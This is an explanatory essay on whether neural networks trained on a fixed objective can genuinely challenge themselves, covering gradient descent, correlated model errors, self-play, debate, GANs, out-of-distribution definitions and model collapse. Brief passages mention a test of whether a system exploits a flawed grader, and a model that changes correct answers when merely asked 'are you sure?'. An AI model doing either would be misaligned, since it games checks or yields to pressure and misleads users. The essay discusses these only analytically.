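# Whether AI trained by backpropagation on a fixed objective can think against itself

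## The argument and the terms it uses

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a sentence or a chess position into an output. Developers pick a quantity for the system to raise or lower, such as its error in predicting the next word of a text or its rate of winning a game. An automatic procedure changes the weights in many small steps to improve that quantity, which is called the training objective. The objective is "fixed" in the sense that the system cannot change it.

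Some critics hold that an AI trained by backpropagation on a fixed objective cannot get beyond what it learned from. They say that when it plays against a copy of itself, argues with itself or reviews its own answers, it encounters only its own habits. A person can come to doubt a belief, and later doubt the reasons that once made it convincing, but the critics deny that a trained network can do the same. If they are right, developers can gain only so much by letting models train and check one another.

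### How training changes a model

Gradient descent is the procedure that changes the weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to using a ball to look for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark. You put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. The ball's position stands for the current weights, and the height of the ground stands for the error. Each step replaces a weight w with w − ε × (slope of the error with respect to w), where ε is a small number called the learning rate. The ball may settle in a hollow that is not the lowest point.

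Each step requires the slope for every weight, and backpropagation computes these slopes. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by a weight a and then multiply the result by a weight b. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, an input of 2 becomes 1 after the first multiplication and 2 at the output. If the correct output is 3, the error is −1, and the objective, half the squared error, is 0.5.

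*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives the rule for the slopes as "gradient = error × input". For b, the error is −1 and the incoming number is 1, so the slope is −1. For a, the error first passes back through b, which doubles it to −2; the incoming number is 2, so the slope is −4. Backpropagation is named for this backward step. Gradient descent then moves each weight against its slope. With a learning rate of 0.05, b goes from 2 to 2.05 and a from 0.5 to 0.7. The same input now produces 2.87, and the objective drops below 0.01. Large models are trained the same way, with billions of weights in many layers.

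The argument against such systems starts from two facts about this procedure. The weights change only in response to the training examples, and every step uses the error formula without changing it.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the objective is to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. The error is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If a text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The model with the lowest average error is one that reproduces the frequencies of the text. If 70% of the passages on some question give one answer and 30% give another,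 that model gives the answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, whichever is true.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making those that scored well more likely, so it doesn't need a supplied answer. The score may come from human raters or from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game. Developers usually pretrain a language model before applying reinforcement learning.

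Reinforcement learning doesn't score a model against human examples, so the model can in principle do better than anything it has read. But only attempts the model actually makes can be rewarded. If one attempt in a thousand is correct and the model makes eight, the chance that any of them is correct is below 1%. The model also learns from its own attempts, which makes it harder to say where its training data end.

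### Three premises and a conclusion

No single text states the whole argument. The version that follows is a reconstruction from its best-developed parts.

1. Confinement: training by gradient descent on a fixed objective keeps a model within its training distribution, meaning the mix of data or situations on which it trains, with how often each occurs.
2. Shared limits: an opponent, debater or critic made from the same model and trained on the same objective has the same blind spots.
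3. Fixed standard: real self-challenge includes questioning the standard that one has to meet, and a fixed objective rules this out.

Conclusion: such systems can imitate self-challenge but cannot do it.

Hector Zenil of King's College London has taken the formal part of the argument furthest. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that a model trained only to match its own output has no direction in which to improve. The philosophical part owes most to the Oxford physicist David Deutsch. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that thinking includes creating and revising one's own objectives, so training a program to meet a preset, testable objective cannot produce a thinker.

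Neither would accept the whole argument. Zenil and colleagues say explicitly that their objection does not apply to a program that learns chess by playing itself. Deutsch objects to the method, but he thinks artificial general intelligence must be possible, since a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical process, including those in the brain. He makes that case in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form.

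Hanada illustrates confinement with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs that include a few white dogs and no white cats. The rule "white means dog" lowers the error on those photographs, so training can instil it, and the network may then label a white cat as a dog. But machine learning aims at good performance on new data, which developers measure on photographs that they kept out of training. A network that labels a new brown cat correctly has done something other than repeat a stored case. Confinement therefore has to mean more than "the model only gives back what it saw", and much of the argument depends on how one defines confinement.

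The white cat example also illustrates shared limits. An exact copy of the network, used to check the label, will also output "dog". A network trained on different photographs might output a different label, which is one reason Hanada gives for averaging the answers of several models. Zenil and colleagues warn that when one model family both generates proposals and judges them, a rising score may reflect growing agreement rather than growing competence.

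Measurements on language models partly support this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The researchers also scored models using another model's answers as the key. The judging model overrated weaker models because it accepted the mistakes they shared with it. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

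*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives "blind spot" a more exact meaning. It tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough order-of-magnitude answers. When one model answers the same question several times, part of its error varies between tries and part is constant. The varying parts were practically uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032), so averaging repeated answers removes them. The constant part, or blind spot, remains however often the model is asked, so a copy of the model cannot correct it just by giving its own answer.

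The same measurements also cast doubt on the premise as critics usually put it, which stresses that *the same* model is involved. Among the 15 small models, average errors per question correlated at 0.83 between different models (about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values), and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three rival companies, and found an average error correlation of 0.77; it gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Kim and colleagues did find that a common developer raises agreement on errors, but only by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided. So if shared blind spots are a problem for self-challenge, bringing in another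 company's model helps less than it might seem to.

Still, the models' errors only partly overlap. On the first of those leaderboards, two models that were both wrong gave different wrong answers 40% of the time, so they could still disagree. All these studies also compare answers that the models gave separately. They do not test whether a model can spot a fault when shown the faulty reasoning, which is what a critic does.

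The fixed standard premise combines two claims, one about what self-challenge is and one about what a fixed objective prevents, and a reader can reject either. Deutsch's example is a chess program, which cannot decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one. A language model can write an essay against next-word prediction, but a defender of the premise will answer that the essay doesn't change what training rewards.

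### How the premises join

Confinement and shared limits concern what a system can find; fixed standard concerns what it can doubt.

Suppose a model can detect a certain set F of faults in an answer. A second copy detects the same set, so the pair detects nothing more than one model does. Two models with different sets, F and G, together detect every fault in either set. Confinement alone would therefore not rule out self-challenge between models, since two networks confined to different photographs can correct each other. The claim of shared limits rules out such correction between copies. It depends on confinement, because two copies that have the same blind spots today may lose them if training on the results of their games or arguments can carry both beyond their data.

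The fixed standard claim can support the conclusion without the other two claims. If real self-challenge requires doubt about the standard, and a fixed objective rules out such doubt, the conclusion follows however much the system can discover. But the conclusion is then partly a matter of definition, because a program could prove new theorems and overturn its own earlier proofs and still count as imitating. Anyone who wants to predict what these systems will fail to achieve has to defend confinement. If the prediction is about what the systems can gain from one another, they have to defend shared limits too.

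The argument can therefore lose a premise and keep some force.

If confinement fails, a system may reach results that do not appear in its data. Its copies would still not warn it of a mistake they share, so the correction would have to come through the score. The system would also still have no influence over the goal.

If the claim of shared limits is false, a copy can catch errors that the original missed. Arguing with itself then makes a model more reliable, but all its conclusions still lie within its training distribution. The self-challenge is real, but it only corrects errors and does not lead to discovery.

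If the fixed-standard premise is false, the remaining claim is that the system may question anything, including its own objective, but only with objections that its training has made it able to raise.

If a critic can no longer rely on confinement or shared limits, the most natural fallback seems to me to be that a program can keep overturning its own best play without ever evaluating whether winning should be the goal.

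### The proposed ways out

Researchers have proposed several methods by which a model might challenge itself. In self-play, a system competes against a current or past version of itself, or solves problems that such a version sets. In debate, several models answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's, or two models argue opposite sides before a judge who rewards the winner. In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own answer and may revise it.

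All of them use a model against itself or a similar model, so the premise of shared limits is the first objection to them. The premise does not address whether anything in the process is independent of the model, and the methods' success may depend on that. Zenil and colleagues point out that a chess program can generate all its own games but does not control the rules or the winning condition. An external signal is information of this kind, whose correctness does not depend on the model being trained. Training without one, in which a model learns only from its own outputs, is a closed loop. A game's rules and winning condition provide an external signal, but it is much less clear where one would come from when two language models argue about history or one model rereads its own essay.

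## What counts as challenging oneself, and as leaving the training distribution

Critics say that a trained network cannot challenge itself or leave its training distribution, but neither phrase has one agreed meaning. People use "challenging oneself" for at least four activities, and a system may do well at one and badly at another.

### Four kinds of adversarial thought

Playing an opponent's role means making the arguments or moves that the opponent would make. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test this in *The Ideological Turing Test*, responding to fellow economist Paul Krugman's suggestion that liberals can simulate conservatives but not the reverse. In the procedure, quoted in LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests*, Caplan joins five liberal social scientists in a chat room, liberal readers question all six for an hour, and the readers then vote on who is pretending. Caplan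 passes if the readers pick him hardly more often than the one time in six expected from random guessing.

Finding real errors in one's own work is a different skill. An examiner can test it by giving a system samples of its own work whose errors are already known, then counting both the errors it finds and the false alarms it raises. False alarms matter because a system that objects to everything will find every error.

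A player may also look for strategies that defeat the ones she uses now. She can test a new strategy by playing it against her old one, but a win doesn't prove that the new strategy is better in general. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to whatever beats her last choice wins every such match, yet after three switches she is back to her original choice. A fuller test therefore adds opponents other than her own earlier versions.

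A student questions the standard of success when she asks whether an exam measures anything worth knowing. To test whether a programming system can do this, an examiner could score it with a set of checks that accept a certain wrong program, then see whether it reports the flaw even though exploiting it would earn a higher score. To meet the standard in Deutsch's argument, the system would also have to adopt a different objective and act on it.

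### Hard cases

A language model that argues the other side on a user's instruction is playing an opponent's role, and judges could give it Caplan's test. Pretraining prepares it almost directly for that test by rewarding it for predicting what people with all kinds of views write next. Passing would be little evidence that the model can do the other activities, because it may recite the standard objections to an argument and miss the step that is wrong. LessWrong treats a person's pass as a sign of deep understanding of the opposing view, but with a model, one would first have to rule out that it had reproduced arguments from its training text.

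A model that changes its answers when a user questions them shows some ability to find errors only if it changes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and is asked "are you sure?" after each one. If it changes 30% of its answers whether or not they were right, it loses 21 correct answers and gains at most 9. The model looks self-critical, but it hasn't distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones.

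A chess player who looks for a refutation of her own plan uses the same brain and habits that she used to make the plan. She asks a different question, and the rules of chess determine whether the refutation works. Most people would say that she is challenging herself, although her goal is still checkmate. If a program that does the same is only imitating, the reason can't just be that its goal is fixed. Deutsch would answer that she, unlike the program, could decide to stop playing to win.

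A lawyer paid to oppose a claim may find its weaknesses even if she thinks the claim is sound. Courts rely on such work, so opposition can be useful even when the opponent doesn't believe the claim is wrong. But she is attacking someone else's case, not challenging herself. Only the court as a whole could be said to challenge itself, because it hears both lawyers before it decides.

The same question of where the system begins and ends comes up with generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Such a system consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into an image, for example. The discriminator receives either a real image from the training data or one of the generator's, and outputs the probability D that the image is real. It adjusts its weights to raise

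average of log D on real images + average of log(1 − D) on generated images,

and the generator adjusts its own weights to lower the same sum. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to police and counterfeiters.

For any generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is how often an image occurs among real images and p_g is how often the generator produces it. If an image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the output is 0.75. The discriminator thus detects real faults in the generator's output, and each network learns to beat the other's current strategy. Backpropagation trains both on one fixed formula, and neither can assess that formula. If the two networks count as a single system, it finds errors in its own output.

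The case also supports the critics. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, if the networks could represent any function, the contest would have a single optimum, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for everything. The adversary is effective, but it pushes the system towards its data because its standard is resemblance to that data. The rules of chess contain no such standard, so a chess opponent has no reason to push a player towards past games.

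An adversary can also be too strong to be useful. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor images so confidently that the gradient nearly vanishes and the generator learns little. "Generative Adversarial Nets" therefore suggests training the generator to maximize log D, where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated image being real. This objective has the same end point but gives larger gradients at that stage.

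### Two readings of "genuinely"

Someone who accepts all these verdicts can still ask whether any of the machines *genuinely* challenges itself. On a functional reading, a process is genuine self-challenge if it reliably finds what a challenge ought to find, such as errors or better strategies. On an intrinsic reading, the system must also understand the objection or have a stake in the outcome.

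The tests above are directly relevant to the functional reading if they include a control. If two copies of a model argue for ten rounds and find an error, the experimenter should also let one copy make the same number of separate attempts. The arguing has added nothing if the single copy finds as much.

Evidence about understanding is less direct, but researchers can gather some. They can reword a flawed argument and see whether the model still finds the flaw. They can check whether it applies an objection to a new case, including its own later work, or examine the network's internal computations to see whether the fault it named is what changed its answer. Success on all of these tests would not convince people who think a system could pass them without understanding anything. Failure would still be informative, because a model that spots an error in one wording but misses it in another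 has probably matched a pattern.

It is much less clear what could show that a model has a stake. A person who discovers that she was wrong may lose years of work or some of her reputation. Training changes a model's weights according to its score, but whether the score matters to the model depends on whether anything can matter to it, and behaviour alone seems unlikely to settle that. It is also not obvious that a stake improves criticism. The lawyer has a stake in winning, which gives her a reason to overlook weaknesses in her side's case.

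The argument's predictions also depend on which reading the critic uses. A critic who uses the intrinsic reading may be right that nothing in the machine understands the objections it produces, but that is no reason to expect the machine to miss any particular error.

### Three meanings of "outside the training distribution"

The most literal meaning of leaving the training distribution is geometric. A photograph is a list of numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Making a prediction for a new point is interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic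 modeling* (2025), a paper on machine learning for simulating atoms, uses the hull to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution data.

When data has many dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of the earlier points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d earlier points. For d = 100 that is roughly 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

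Pictures made only of black pixels (0) and white pixels (1) show how this can happen. A weighted average of pictures has a 1 at some pixel only if every picture in the average has a 1 there, and the same goes for 0. So no picture is an average of other pictures, and every new one lies outside the hull, even if it differs from a training picture in a single pixel.

Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the training hull can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the data vary in only one way. Their artificial data lay along a single curve, so one number fixed each point's position, but the curve wound through many dimensions. This result is relevant to real photographs, which might vary in only a few ways and so occupy a small part of the space. They also tested a trained network's internal description of photographs,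 which consists of 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, lay inside the training hull. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

If confinement means staying inside the hull, almost no working image classifier is confined. This is only weak support for the defenders, because Hanada's new brown cat almost certainly lies outside the hull of the training photographs, and nobody thinks that recognising it takes original thought. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that a point's position relative to the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) likewise warns against treating every point outside the hull as out of distribution.

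How far an input lies from the convex hull of the training set may matter more than whether it lies outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) studied CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs and trucks. The test photographs lay outside the hull by about 27% of its diameter, which the paper regards as not very far. A classifier learns boundaries between categories inside the hull and extends them to classify images outside it.

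In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) offers critics a better geometric claim. If all the data lie along a line in a plane, predicting a point further along the line requires extrapolation, but predicting a point off the line requires what he calls hyperpolation. Hyperpolation is sometimes possible. Suppose that measurements along a line fit cos(√(x² + 400)). The arbitrary-looking constant suggests that the line is a slice through a circular ripple, cos(√(x² + y²)), at a distance of 20 from the centre. The whole ripple is simpler than the slice, so data from the line support a guess about the entire plane.

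Ord suspected that the generative models of 2024 were poor at such steps, and that this limited their creativity. As an exception, he described models that turn a single photograph into a short film. One photograph contains no information about change over time, but the models can do this because they trained on many films. A step outside the dimensions of the *input* may therefore stay within those of the training data. His suggestion is hard to test for proofs or essays because nobody has specified their dimensions.

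"Outside the training distribution" may instead mean very improbable according to the model, but this definition can give the opposite answer. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports on a model trained on CIFAR-10 that rated photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data, as likelier than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, where a lower figure means a likelier image.

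Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest why. The likeliest individual outcomes can differ from the outcomes one typically sees. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but one typically sees about 600 heads. Typical outcomes can also be individually very improbable. If a language model gives every token on an ordinary 1,000-token page a probability of one half, the page has a probability of about 1 in 10^301. Low probability is therefore no sign that a particular text is new. A more useful quantity is the total probability of all the texts that would do a certain job, such as all correct proofs of a theorem.

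The remaining meaning, the usual one in machine learning, concerns the process that produces the data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls test data out of distribution when inputs and labels together follow different probabilities from those in training. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when someone uses Hanada's network at a shelter full of white cats. Sometimes the relation between inputs and labels changes, as it would if labelers began to count toy cats as cats. For reinforcement learning, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds changes in what the system observes, how the environment responds and what earns a reward.

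Unlike the others, this meaning separates the brown cat from the house numbers, but it is hard to apply to the argument about self-challenge. For a pretrained language model, the process that produces the training data is people writing. People may one day write a proof that nobody has found yet, so it is hard to say whether such a proof comes from a different process.

Self-play also makes it hard to say what counts as leaving the training distribution. The system trains on games from its own current play, so the distribution shifts as the system improves, and the system always remains within it. The claim that a system cannot leave its training distribution is therefore true by definition unless it refers to the data at a fixed moment, such as the data used to train the base model, meaning the model before the training in question.

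### Possible outputs and accessible ones

A strict version of confinement holds that some outputs are simply impossible for a model because nothing like them occurred in its data. For standard language models this is false, for a reason that lies in their last step of computation. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

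probability of token i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j).

The exponential of any finite number is above zero, so softmax gives every token some probability. With three tokens that score 5, 0 and −10, the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.00003%. A model's support is the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero, and softmax "always has full support" (Martins and Astudillo, 2016, *From Softmax to Sparsemax*). The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so it is also above zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that even strings split into tokens in ways the model's own tokeniser would never choose get some probability.

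Many systems set token probabilities below some threshold to zero when they generate text, because very unlikely tokens tend to be nonsense. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes a method that gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. The model then can't generate a string that needs one of the excluded tokens, but developers can lift the restriction without retraining the model.

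Full support also doesn't mean a model can represent every possible set of probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that the output layer computes them from far fewer numbers than there are tokens, which rules out many sets. The model can still rank the right token first and give it a probability to any desired accuracy.

A model with a softmax output gives every possible output some probability, so it isn't strictly confined to its training distribution, but this shows very little about its ability. Even an untrained network gives some probability to a correct proof of every theorem that has one within the permitted length. A serious claim about confinement must therefore be about which outputs a model will produce in a realistic number of attempts.

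*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines when a question is accessible to a model, as part of a method for checking whether reinforcement learning brings new solutions within reach. For each question, let s be the probability that a single response passes the verifier, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct responses. The question is accessible if s exceeds a chosen threshold. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 1,000 attempts and about 95% in 3,000. If s is one in a trillion, 3,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail.

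Accessibility therefore depends on the number of attempts, the developers' text-generation settings and the verifier. Even after 1,000 failures in a row, one can say with 95% confidence only that s is below about 0.3%.

Training can change what is accessible without changing the support. Suppose that a proof takes 20 steps and that the model chooses a workable step one time in ten. It will then complete the proof once in 10^20 attempts, which is more than anyone could make. If training raises the rate to nine in ten at each step, about 12% of attempts succeed. This suggests a testable version of the premise of confinement, which is that training on a fixed objective makes solutions more frequent if they were already accessible to the base model, but does not make other solutions accessible.

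In the proof example, if the model never completes the proof, the training method must reward good steps or easier proofs along the way. Ord describes a similar division in evolution. Mutations can in principle produce any DNA sequence, so complex organs such as eyes were always possible, but evolution reached them through small changes that the environment tested one by one. Softmax likewise lets a language model produce any sequence of tokens in principle, but an external signal has to test its outputs as the environment tests mutations.

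## Models trained on their own output

The most precise version of the confinement premise is a set of theorems about models trained on text or images they produced. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argued that large language models (LLMs) and other generative models must deteriorate as real data disappear from their training. Zenil and colleagues later revised the argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* and withdrew several of its strongest claims.

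### Mixing real and generated data

Zenil treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, a new model learns from a mixture of real data and the current model's output:

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q.

P is the true distribution, such as that of all human writing, and Q is the current model's distribution. α is the share of fresh real data, the only external signal in this formula. At α = 1 the new model trains only on real data, and at α = 0 it trains only on the current model's output. The new model is trained to match P′ as closely as possible.

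In the idealised case, the new model reproduces the mixture perfectly. If α stays the same, the model after t rounds is

Q_t = (1 − (1 − α)^t) P + (1 − α)^t Q_0,

where Q_0 is the starting model. With α = 0.1, the starting model's weight is 0.9^t, which is about 35% after 10 rounds and 10% after 22. The rest is the true distribution. A steady tenth of real data therefore removes the starting model's errors in the end, even though the model itself generates nine tenths of every training set.

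With α = 0, the formula gives Q_t = Q_0, so the model neither improves nor gets worse. This is the formal basis for Zenil and colleagues' claim that such a model has no direction in which to improve. Any deterioration must come from imperfect copying.

### How a closed loop loses variety

Entropy measures how varied a distribution is. It is the average negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

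Zenil's entropy-decay theorem applies to a closed loop in which each round draws N samples from the current model, and the next model is the one that fits those samples best. The theorem assumes the models have enough capacity to overfit, which means matching the particular samples instead of the pattern behind them. Entropy then falls on average from round to round, until the model produces only one output or a few.

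Suppose a model's samples each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an idea, and the next model trains on 1,000 of them. The chance that none contains the idea is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model fitted exactly to samples without the idea gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it because each one trains only on its predecessor's output. If the idea survives, it runs a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Which ideas survive is a matter of chance, because nothing in the process favours good ones over bad ones.

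Common ideas last much longer than rare ones. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ, and show that each round of exact resampling multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of samples per round. Expected diversity therefore halves in about 690 rounds with 1,000 samples per round, and in about 690,000 rounds with a million.

The theorem assumes that networks overfit, which is questionable for real ones. Softmax keeps every probability above zero, though some may be too small to matter in practice. Generalisation is a more serious objection. Zenil himself points out that a program that prints even numbers fits the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and also produces 10 and 12, which are not in the data. He offered this as an advantage of searching for programs over fitting frequencies, but accepts in the revised paper that a neural network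 may learn such rules too. A network that has learned how a certain kind of idea is put together could produce one that was missing from its samples. It could also generalise wrongly, because many rules can fit the same samples.

The revised paper also drops the claim that entropy falls by at least a fixed amount per round. That claim fails once a model gives nearly all its probability to one output, because almost no entropy remains.

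### Drift, and groups of models

Zenil's other main theorem describes how errors build up. Each round of training adds random error from the limited number of samples and the randomness of gradient descent. Zenil represents each output as a list of numbers and tracks the average of the model's outputs. As α tends to zero, nothing pulls this average back to the true one, so it follows a random walk limited only by the range of possible outputs.

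For example, suppose each round of training adds an independent error with a typical size of 1. After 100 rounds of training only on its own output, the model is typically 10 units from where it started. If a tenth of the data is real, each round also shrinks the existing error by a tenth, and the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3.

Zenil extends the argument to groups of models that learn from one another. If ten models all train on their combined output, they keep resampling one shared distribution. Unlike a single model, a group can recover an idea that one member loses, as long as another member still produces it. But once no member produces the idea, the exchange cannot bring it back. Adding more models to a closed loop therefore delays the loss of variety but brings in nothing from outside the group.

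### Why less real data need not mean collapse

The collapse result requires α to tend to zero. Zenil's conclusion exempts systems that keep receiving real data, work from fixed axioms with an unchanging evaluator, or train in a formally specified environment such as chess.

This exemption fits badly with the rest of the critics' argument. Under the fixed standard premise, an objective that the system cannot change is a defect, but in Zenil's analysis such a standard keeps the loop open. A chess program able to redefine checkmate could win every game without getting any better at chess.

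The revised paper shows that collapse does not always follow even when α tends to zero. Suppose the shares of real data in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the idealised case, the fraction of the initial error that remains after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), so 99 rounds reduce it to 1%. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever. The outcomes differ because the first series has an infinite sum and the second has a finite one. With finite samples, the sampling noise must also shrink relative to the correction. Zenil and colleagues prove that this happens in the first series if the number of samples grows as (t + 2)².

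Earlier experiments had suggested that how developers combine the data matters. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on the output of earlier ones. By Zenil's account, language models and image generators quickly lost diversity, and rare kinds of output disappeared first. This became known as model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoid it if developers add the generated data to the original data instead of replacing the original.

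The resampling model explains much of the difference. Suppose developers start with 1,000 real samples, add 1,000 generated ones in each round, and fit the next model exactly to the whole collection. No idea in the original samples can vanish, because those samples stay in the collection. Later batches tend to change the overall frequencies less, because each is a smaller part of the total. The total expected loss of diversity stays below 0.07% however many rounds there are, compared with 0.1% per round when new samples replace old ones. Yet the share of real data falls to a tenth after nine rounds and continues towards zero.

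Keeping old data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't explain how a model could get better than its data, because an idea missing from the original 1,000 samples is still missing.

### What a limit on information rules out

Zenil also gives an information-theoretic reason why a closed loop cannot improve. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. For example, software can make a blurred number plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that the blur completely erased.

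In a closed loop, the next model depends on the world only through the current one, so

I(P; Q_{t+1}) ≤ I(P; Q_t).

A model that never learned the height of a mountain cannot learn it by training on its own text. This follows from the theorem, but Zenil went further and concluded that a closed loop generates no new knowledge at all.

A model can make better use of the information it already has, which is one reason to doubt the stronger conclusion. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites earlier results in which training on a model's own predictions improved on the initial model under suitable conditions. The inequality allows this because it limits information, not accuracy.

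Mathematics provides a stronger reason. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess doesn't know which positions are won, although the rules determine the answer. Working it out gives her no new information by Claude Shannon's definition, which the inequality uses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to an assumption that observers have unlimited computing power and so would know every consequence of the rules at once. Mathematicians, and programs such as AlphaZero that learn a game from its rules, have to compute the consequences and can learn a great deal from doing so.

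Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Among models that run within a given limit on computation, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model. A rough estimate is the area between the model's error curve during training and its final error. A list of random passwords has low epiplexity because the error hardly falls, and so does a simple repeating pattern, because the error falls almost immediately.

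Conway's Game of Life shows how computation can create structure to learn. A few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and from them emerge recognisable objects that move and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but one with limited computing power does better to learn the types of objects and how they behave, so its model contains more structure than the rules themselves. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learned will help with a particular task.

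Zenil and colleagues now accept much of this. They imagine a row of positions, exactly one of which holds a 1. With 1,024 positions, the full row contains 10 bits about where the 1 is. A learner who has inspected half the row has gained 5.5 bits on average and can gain the rest by inspecting further, although the row never changes. They also withdraw Zenil's earlier claim that searching through short programs escapes the data-processing inequality. That claim relied on counting a preference for simple programs as outside information, but neural networks also have built-in preferences, so the same reasoning might have exempted them from the inequality.

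In the revised paper, Zenil and colleagues tested how a more extensive search affects predictions made from the same data. They chose 48 hidden rules that generate sequences of zeros and ones, revealed the first 16 digits of each sequence, and tested predictions of the next 64. Methods that searched a list of candidate rules generally improved when the list included longer rules. The best of these methods got 75% of the digits right on average. A small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, got 54% right after training on the same 16 digits. This is weak evidence about what neural networks can do, because the hidden rules came from the collection that the search methods used, which the transformer could not access.

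Zenil compares the supposed limit to Immanuel Kant's distinction between analytic judgements, which state what a concept already contains, and synthetic ones, which add something to it. He places current generative models on the analytic side. But Kant classed arithmetic as synthetic even though he thought it needed no observations, so the comparison gives little reason to think that a closed system couldn't do new mathematics. Such a system needs a reliable way to tell valid derivations from invalid ones, and matching its own outputs does not provide that.

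### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier changes the distribution the model is trained to match. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and trains on all its answers, fitting them perfectly leaves it at 20%. If a verifier first discards the wrong answers, the same training makes the model more accurate. Zenil's closed-loop theorems do not cover this case, because the data no longer follow the model's distribution.

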